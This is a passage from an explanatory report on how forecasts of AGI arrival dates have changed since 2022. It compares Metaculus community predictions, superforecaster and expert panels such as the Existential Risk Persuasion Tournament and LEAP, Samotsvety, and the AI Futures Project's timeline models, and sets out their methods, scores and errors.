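| 2022, before the sharp fall | October 2042 | About 20 | | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5 to 6 | | Hadshar |
| 2023 | January 2026 | Under 3 | | The Decoder |
| Before December 2024 | 21 October 2027 | About 3 or more | December 2025 to March 2032 | Metaculus |
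| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 | December 2025 to May 2030 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 | January 2026 to June 2030 | Metaculus |
| About 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 | | Anthony, on Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 2.1 | | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 0.9 | September 2026 to November 2029 | Metaculus |

**First general AI system**

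| Date of forecast | Median date | Years away | Middle half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | About 50 | | 80,000 Hours |
| 2022, before the sharp fall | Mid-2057 | About 35 | | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 17 to 18 | | Hadshar |
| 2023 | October 2031 | About 8 | | The Decoder |
| By 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | At least 5.1 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
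| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 | November 2027 to December 2041 | Metaculus |
| About 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Anthony, on Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 | | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |

By the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the weak date had already moved about 14 years earlier and the general date about 17. Over the next months, the weak date moved roughly another two years earlier and the general date another eight or nine.

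The general date then stopped falling steadily and moved more than three years later between February and October 2025, so the remaining time grew from about five years to more than seven and a half. This was a real reversal, since eight months without AGI would justify only a small delay. 80,000 Hours also reported in February 2026 that the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance had each moved two years later in a year. The forecast may also have swung before February 2025, since one undated copy from before that month's figure gave 29 November 2031 on Metaculus, and another from before December 2024 gave July 2032.

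The weak date, by contrast, moved about two and a half years later between 2023 and July 2026. Roughly three years passed in that time, so the event stayed about two or three years away. One Metaculus copy from before December 2024 showed November 2027, later than the medians of the following summer. The 2023 median was January 2026, and that month passed without a resolution, though one miss does not discredit the forecasters. The repeated delay looks like the "moving horizon" that Sarma and colleagues describe in older predictions, only much closer.

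Both dates moved earlier again between the July and October 2026 copies, the weak date by almost a year and the general date by almost two. The size of this latest shift depends on the archive date of the October copy, because the page itself is undated. The page must date from after mid-May, because it includes the result of a question about Italian gas storage on 15 May. Users had also narrowed their forecast for the year's best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, to between 94.4% and 98.3%, which fits a date late in the year. Together, these clues make an October date plausible but don't prove it.

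The October figures probably do not yet reflect a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes how other forecasters brought their dates forward in November after reading the report.

### Self-selected forecasters with a distant payoff

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is near have more reason to answer one about it. On a day in 2022 when the Metaculus median for the general question was 2040, superforecasters in the tournament Hadshar describes had a median of 2060 for a similar question. Their version replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*, which should have made the criteria easier to meet and the date earlier. The 20-year difference presumably comes from who answered and how they discussed the question, but it does not show which group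 was right.

The two groups were not fully independent either. One tournament team noted that the Metaculus date for weak AGI had moved six years closer that year, and argued that deferring somewhat to Metaculus might be wise because of its track record.

As in the researcher surveys, a constant bias would not affect how far the dates moved. But the bias may not be constant here, because the number of people forecasting on the weak question rose from 747 in 2023 to about 1,800 in 2026. Turnover matters even more because Metaculus weights recent forecasts heavily. Without the histories of individual users, nobody can tell how much of the later drift in 2025 came from people changing their minds and how much came from different people being active.

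Scoring gives only limited protection against bias. Users earn points when a question resolves, and both questions can stay open until about 2200. Someone who predicts AGI in 2028 can expect a score soon, but someone who predicts 2090 will probably never receive one, and so has little reason to forecast or to update an old forecast. The people with the latest dates may therefore be missing from the median or have very little weight in it.

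Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* gives other reasons to forecast carefully, such as wanting to be right, to learn and to contribute to a public resource. Those motives don't depend on when a question resolves. The problem also shrinks as the expected date gets closer, and the community now gives a 50% chance that the weak question will resolve before September 2027. But users who expect a long wait still have less to gain from forecasting carefully.

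### Tests that could delay the answer

A system could transform office work and research without being able to build a model car. Companies might also never run the required tests. In either case, the Metaculus date would come later than the arrival of what most people mean by AGI.

Users seem to expect something like this, judging by a companion question on how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025 the median was 32.8 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI gives the middle of 2030, about three years before the median date for the *general* system. By October 2026 the median had fallen to 28.1 months, and the same sum gives January 2030, ten months before the general date. Taken literally, these forecasts imply that superintelligence would arrive before a system that can pass four tests designed for people.

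This comparison is only suggestive, because adding two medians does not necessarily give the median of the sum, and only 357 people had answered the companion question as of October 2026, compared with about 1,900 for the general one. Still, a delay caused by the robotics test would produce this pattern.

The resolution rules partly address this problem. A developer's credible statement can replace a demonstration, so a company does not have to show its system assembling a toy car in public. The official date is the day the system is first publicly described, so slow judging need not delay it. But a developer still has to claim, or a committee has to believe, that the system could pass every test, so the rules do not help when a system excels at research but is clumsy with robotic hands.

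In the October 2026 forecast for the weak question, the community gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, a month before the page was archived. Users may have thought that an existing system might already qualify and that Metaculus would backdate the official answer. Alternatively, some users may have left old forecasts in place, though the weighting limits their effect, or the page may be somewhat older than its archive date. If the first explanation is right, part of the remaining uncertainty is about how Metaculus will apply its rules, not about what AI can do.

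### What the scored questions show

Metaculus has a good general record. It says that its community prediction beat 99.5% of participants in a large forecasting contest in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. Its record on AI questions is more relevant here, and in 2023 it scored its predictions on all 152 AI questions that had resolved by then.

Of these, 64 had yes-or-no answers. For each of them, the Brier score is

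(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The community scored 0.207, only a modest improvement. But hard questions produce poor scores even for good forecasters. In a simulation of the same 64 questions, a perfectly calibrated community did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

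The other 88 questions, like the AGI questions, had a number or a date as the answer. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores for whether the answer falls below each possible cut-off. The community scored 0.096, while a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the permitted range would have scored 0.172. This is a clearer success, although the baseline is easy to beat. On an AGI question whose range runs to 2200, a forecaster can improve on an even spread just by giving the last decade less probability.

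Metaculus was scoring its own site, and it cautioned that a good record across many AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. The questions covered funding, laws and company strategy as well as technical progress, and only those that resolved within the site's short lifetime could be scored. In 2022 the general date was 17 years away, and the site had not existed long enough to test a forecast over that distance. The general date is now four years away, which is short enough to compare with resolved questions, though none of them concerned anything like the arrival of AGI.

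The scores do not show a consistent lean toward early or late dates either. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Prieto cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias toward overestimating progress. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had mostly underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. If Metaculus users did the same, they were wrong to move their dates later in 2025, but Todd's examples do not include scores for Metaculus.

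It is also unclear whether AI forecasters' skill on ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), they now match the best people on traditional questions. But they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if some event happened. People may generalise better than those systems did, but the result is a reason not to assume that forecasters who are accurate on elections and benchmark scores will also be accurate on the date of AGI.

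## Superforecasters and standing expert panels

Superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022, but the forecasts of the experts surveyed alongside them have hardly changed. In October 2022, the median superforecaster in a large tournament gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2050. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters on a standing panel gave it roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The panel's experts gave it about the same chance by 2050, close to what the tournament's experts had said. Both groups still expect AGI about two decades later than the heads of AI companies do, although both groups have already underestimated AI progress in many of their shorter-term forecasts.

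### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 169 participants as superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Hadshar says the organisers wanted to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast more accurately.

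The organisers counted AGI as having arrived if Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, would affirm that it existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050. The median expert gave 3% and 45.5%. The five AI experts among them had a median of 9% for 2030. At most 15 experts answered, so replacing one or two could have changed the expert median noticeably.

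On the tournament's version of the general Metaculus question, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the system the question describes would arrive before 2035.

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament. Participants who expected AGI early cited the language and image models of the previous two years and the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that larger versions of existing systems would be enough for AGI. Those who expected it late replied that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years, and that current methods would need a fundamental breakthrough. One team admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

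A follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023 shows that participants held these numbers loosely. The institute now defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the 20.5% chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. The stricter definition may explain the difference, as may the lack of team discussion and rewards in the follow-up.

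Other answers in the same survey were inconsistent even when the definition stayed the same. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. Experts gave 16% and 10%, though a later deadline cannot make an event less likely. The 2070 question was about "transformative AI", which may have led people to imagine the event more vividly. Given these inconsistencies, a difference of a few percentage points between two long-range forecasts means little.

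### How the 2022 forecasts scored

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
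| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts assigned the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four failures are not independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all four outcomes, and a forecaster who misjudged it would have missed on every row.

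Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions, despite the experts' advantage on AI. The experts did worse on climate technology because they overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. Developers captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. The AI scores are therefore good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress in this period, but weaker evidence that experts have special insight into AI.

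The resolved questions also provide little direct evidence about AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risks. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the Bostrom question first resolves. Superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and AI specialists put it at 9%.

### Samotsvety's earlier date

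Less than three months after the tournament closed, Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. Its members met on 21 January 2023 to revise their forecasts at the request of the research organisation Epoch. Samotsvety (2023) published eight people's answers, which ranged from 20% to 40% for 2030. Even the lowest was 20 times the median superforecaster's probability in the tournament.

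The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain this. Samotsvety dated AGI to when developers build a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against someone from the best-informed 5% of the population who can consult experts. It also told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition. Selection is a more likely cause, since Samotsvety warned that members who find AI important may have been more willing to take part. It also warned that its good record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year.

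The headline date of 2041 is the average of the eight members' median dates, which run from 2034 to 2060. The two latest dates, 2050 and 2060, make the average later than the median of the eight, which is 2038.

Samotsvety's update is also one of the few cases in which nearly the same people published two forecasts. In late 2022 the team gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. By January 2023 it put the chance for the same deadline above 50%. The members attributed the change to further discussion, time spent using the newest systems, and a shift from general statistical arguments to thinking through AI progress year by year. They mentioned Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI as further evidence. They did not cite any AI executive's AGI dates.

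ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) dates a Samotsvety forecast to January 2026, with a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. Samotsvety gave the same figures in January 2023, so the entry is almost certainly the old forecast with the wrong year. It is not evidence that the team reconsidered its forecast and kept it.

### The people who answered LEAP twice

The Forecasting Research Institute began its LEAP surveys, which it calls waves, in June 2025. Their aim, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is to map the full range of views among experts and the public. At launch, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

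In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists estimated how much AI would matter to society by 2040. They used the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by impact. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist spread 100% across the levels, and the institute calculated an average level from the answers. It repeated the question in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

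| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Both columns cover the same 264 experts and superforecasters, so this is the strongest evidence in any of these surveys that individuals changed their minds. Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts, and the difference between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level.

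Most participants did not change their answers by much. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a level. The averages rose partly through many small revisions. Superforecasters most often considered "technology of the decade" the most likely level in the first survey and "technology of the century" in the second. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

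The scale measures importance rather than timing. A panelist could give a higher answer because she expected AGI sooner, or because she expected ordinary AI tools to spread further.

### AGI dates in 2022 and 2026

Wave 8 also asked when AGI would arrive. The superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely.

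Without that condition, each median becomes a chance of about 40% by the same year, which can be compared with the earlier forecasts.

| Group | Date of forecast | AGI around mid-century | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 20.5% by 2050 | 74.8% |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | About 40% by 2047 | 80% |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | 45.5% by 2050 | 85% |
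| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | About 40% by 2050 | 80% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 63% by 2050 | 81% |

Superforecasters have roughly doubled their estimate of the probability of AGI by mid-century, but have barely changed their estimate for the end of the century. They had mostly accepted by 2022 that AGI would come, and even then they disagreed with Samotsvety almost entirely about when it would arrive.

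LEAP's definition of AGI looks at least as demanding as the tournament's test, which was Bostrom's approval. This makes the shift more convincing, because it might have been larger if the test had stayed the same. LEAP's superforecasters may not be the same people who took part in the tournament, but the institute chose both groups for their accuracy in past forecasting competitions.

The comparison between experts is much weaker. The tournament's answer came from at most 15 people, who worked on existential risk, while LEAP's experts include dozens of economists and policy researchers. If the tournament's experts were unusually inclined to expect early AGI, the two medians could look the same even if experts in general had changed their dates. The published AI researchers discussed earlier did change theirs. So the table supports the claim that superforecasters have caught up with the experts,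 but it doesn't show that the experts' dates stayed the same.

### Eight-hour tasks by 2030 and AGI by 2050

Both groups of panelists expect AI to do a full day's programming about two decades before they expect AGI. The institute asked about METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

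The two views are consistent. Software is one field, and programs are unusually easy to check. LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to beat strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the last occupation in which AI does so. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of reaching that standard by 2035 in each of ten groups of occupations, independently of the others. The chance that it does so in all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In practice, progress in one field usually helps in others, so the real figure would be higher, but still below 90%.

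The success rate also matters, because a system that fails one task in five may be very useful to a programmer who checks its work without being able to replace her. LEAP's question is about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects her colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later year than the one in which she herself expects AGI.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly argues that another group of forecasters may have reasons other than slow benchmark progress for expecting human-level AI late. But Epoch also found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. A large error in one kind of forecast is therefore some reason to reconsider the other.

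The experts' forecasts for programming are harder to reconcile with each other. When Wave 8 opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, or about 1.2 doublings in eight months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, which experts did not expect until 2030, three or four years later. They were in effect predicting that progress would slow sharply at the start of 2027. Superforecasters, who forecast 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, expected a milder slowdown. Medians from separate questions need not fit together perfectly, but this mismatch is large enough to suggest that many experts gave the eight-hour date without extending the trend they had just forecast.

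On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result accounted for most of the growth both groups had expected by December.

### The disagreement with company leaders

When the institute published LEAP's first results in November 2025, it wrote that AI company leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel expected superhuman abilities later. The median expert also expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030. That is less than the 6.8% growth that past trends would give, but far from the mass unemployment that some executives have warned of.

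The experts who work in the AI industry did not clearly side with the executives. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is useful evidence about the company researchers who are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), which is too few to rule out a distinct view inside those companies.

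LEAP panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030, and the average expert answered 23%. To support its contrast, the institute incorrectly reported this figure as the chance the average expert gave the rapid scenario of being the best match.

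The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why this matters. Adapting one of his examples, suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

Her best answer under the institute's scoring is therefore 36%. A panelist who had the same opinion of her colleagues but answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. An average answer of 23% could reflect quite different beliefs, depending on how people read the question.

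Some panelists read it as a plain question about probability. titotal cites a superforecaster who admitted to doing so, and suspects that many others did too, because the question ran to three and a half pages and did not repeat the instruction at the end. The institute corrected its wording but defended the design, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of a future vote, while people may never agree on which scenario came true. It added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this but suggested that the institute also ask people directly for their own probabilities.

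A commenter under the same post objected that even the slow scenario was too ambitious, since it included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, which may have pushed their answers up. The institute replied that panelists only had to choose the *best* match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

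The disagreement with company leaders remains without the faulty number, and the AGI medians in Wave 8 show it more clearly because they come with a definition and a year. A separate 2026 survey led by Ezra Karger, an economist who also works on LEAP, asked people which of three such scenarios they thought likeliest. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop*, superforecasters favoured slower progress than AI experts did. That fits LEAP's early waves better than Wave 8, where superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

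### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

LEAP has been running for little more than a year, but AI has already passed several of its forecasts for the end of 2026 and even for 2030. In Wave 4 (20 November to 20 December 2025), panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

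However, the benchmark is small. A reader commented on the article that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the combined total by two, which is a clear improvement but less dramatic than the percentages make it look.

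Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with events in October 2026 and found that progress had also outpaced them elsewhere. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, he had forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The top score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

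The largest forecasting error may have been in mathematics. In LEAP's early waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public were the slowest, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. The ranking is informal, because he chose which forecasts to include and scored himself as well as others. But it agrees with the tournament's AI scores, which the institute calculated separately and for an earlier period.

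Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Someone whose AGI date depends on how slowly businesses change could therefore treat the past year as evidence for that date. This evidence matters little under LEAP's definition of AGI, which concerns what a commercially available system can do rather than how widely companies use it.

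The panel has not published an AGI date since Wave 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which ended on 7 July. In both waves, panelists forecast what would follow if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. Even in the rapid case, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050.

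Many panelists also differ from the executives in doubting that AGI would transform the economy quickly, even if it arrived on the companies' schedule. A new AGI date would not settle this disagreement. The panelists' AGI dates of 2047 and 2050 were published before the mathematics results of September 2026.

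## Forecasters who build timeline models

Forecasters who calculate AGI dates from explicit models now give much earlier dates than they did in 2022, but their dates did not move steadily earlier. The best-known group, the AI Futures Project, moved its dates later during 2025, then made them about eighteen months earlier in April 2026 and moved them earlier again that November. In its latest update, the group expects AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. These forecasters publish many of their inputs, so readers can often tell whether a date moved because of new measurements or a changed assumption.

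### Cotra's compute model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By 2022 her median was about 2040.

The model compares two amounts of computation. One is the amount a developer would need to train a transformative system. Nobody knows this number, so Cotra estimated it from several biological reference points, including the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the far larger amount that went into its evolution. She weighted these estimates by how plausible she found them, and assumed that better algorithms would lower the requirement over time. The other amount is what a developer could afford, which is the most anyone would spend on training multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. The chance of transformative AI by year t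 is then roughly

P(t) = Pr[needed(t) ≤ affordable(t)]

The reference points differ by many orders of magnitude, so the date depends heavily on the weight given to each. Cotra moved her median to 2040 partly because she pictured a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, so her two medians are not for exactly the same event.

### *AI 2027* and the later dates that followed

The AI Futures Project estimates when AI will be able to do the work of an AI company, and how much faster AI would then improve, instead of starting from biology. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarises the April 2025 forecast, in which AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

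Part of the scenario's authority came from a 2021 blog post by its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, that described the next five years of AI with unusual accuracy. Among his mistakes, he expected American restrictions on chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022.

The project's most likely single year was 2027, which many readers mistook for its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. The project's medians were also later than 2027, and the subtitle of the Astral Codex Ten article was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

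The project has since dated several milestones, and its updates are easy to misread without their definitions.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI |
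| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An AI counts as an automated coder if the company would prefer having it without engineers to having engineers without AI, though the company might still gain a lot from having both. When the project plots its own "AGI" forecasts over time, it uses top-expert-dominating AI, a much harder milestone to reach than either of the first two.

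In December 2025 the project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new one puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. The new model tracks "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding, which speeds up research on algorithms and so makes effective compute grow faster. Once AI can do all the coding, people still contribute mainly research taste, the ability to pick informative experiments.

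The dates moved later in significant part because the project now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation. In the old model, early coding tools did more to shorten the wait for better ones.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, set his own forecast later than its model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He recalls in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written with Kokotajlo and Halstead, that the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. By early 2026, his median for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, was 2032.

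| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | After 2027 | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 (automated coder) | Early 2032 (automated coder) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (automated coder) | Mid-2030 (automated coder) |
| Before the November 2026 update | End of 2028 (superhuman AI researcher) | About 2030 (superhuman AI researcher) |
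| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) |

These medians have very wide ranges around them. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. Lifland's range ran from 2028 to 2165.

### AI-safety leaders in February 2026

A survey from February 2026, between the project's shift to later dates and its first shift back, gives a rough idea of what the wider AI-safety community expected. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, asked attendees about AGI before the event and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

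The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The median year for a 25% chance was 2030 among the 48 people who also answered that optional question. Of all respondents, 22% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% gave it at least that chance by 2035.

The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. Those roles include a good deal of physical work, which several respondents said pushed their dates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The definition resembles a slightly relaxed version of full automation of labor (FAOL), which AI Impacts' respondents put at 2098 in December 2024. The 65-year difference between the two surveys' dates is far too large for the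 remaining 10% of roles to explain easily.

Selection probably explains more of it. When the organisers published the results, one commenter pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to make a career of preventing AI catastrophes. Another complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for holding a particular set of views. The survey is still a useful baseline because it shows that 2027 was an unusually early date even among people who work on AI risk.

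### What moved the April 2026 forecast

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

At that point the model still used METR's time horizon as the measure of how capable an automated coder has to be. The project gave four reasons for the new dates, some based on new data and others on changed assumptions. It now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

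A rough calculation shows how much the lower requirement was worth. Going from a one-year horizon to a three-year horizon takes

log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings

At 4 to 4.5 months per doubling, that is six to seven months. Kokotajlo's median moved by about eighteen months, so his decision to lower the requirement accounts for a little over a third of the change. Its share would be smaller if the last doublings come faster than the earlier ones, as Kokotajlo expects, and larger if they take longer than the project estimated. Most of the revision seems to come from faster measured progress and the other changes to the model.

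No experiment could have shown him whether one year or three is right. The project later wrote that there might be no finite time horizon that corresponds to an automated coder, because a system could finish very long tasks of the kind METR can test and still fail at other parts of the job.

A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that its forecasts had moved only partway back from the previous winter's dates to the original ones. The commenter was replying to another forecaster, who had first claimed to stand between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked the numbers and decided that Lifland was closer, adding that these views "aren't that stable on reflection". Many people who give dates to the nearest half-year probably hold similarly unstable views.

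### A different way to calculate the date in August

By August the project had looked for a replacement for time horizons and settled on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If AI lets an engineer do two days' work in one, the uplift is 2. Lifland and colleagues assume in their simplest version that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If u₀ is today's uplift, u* is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and d is the doubling time, then the wait is

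t = d × log₂[(u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts an automated coder in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which matter most.

| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April | 13 months | September 2027 |
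| Present uplift is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
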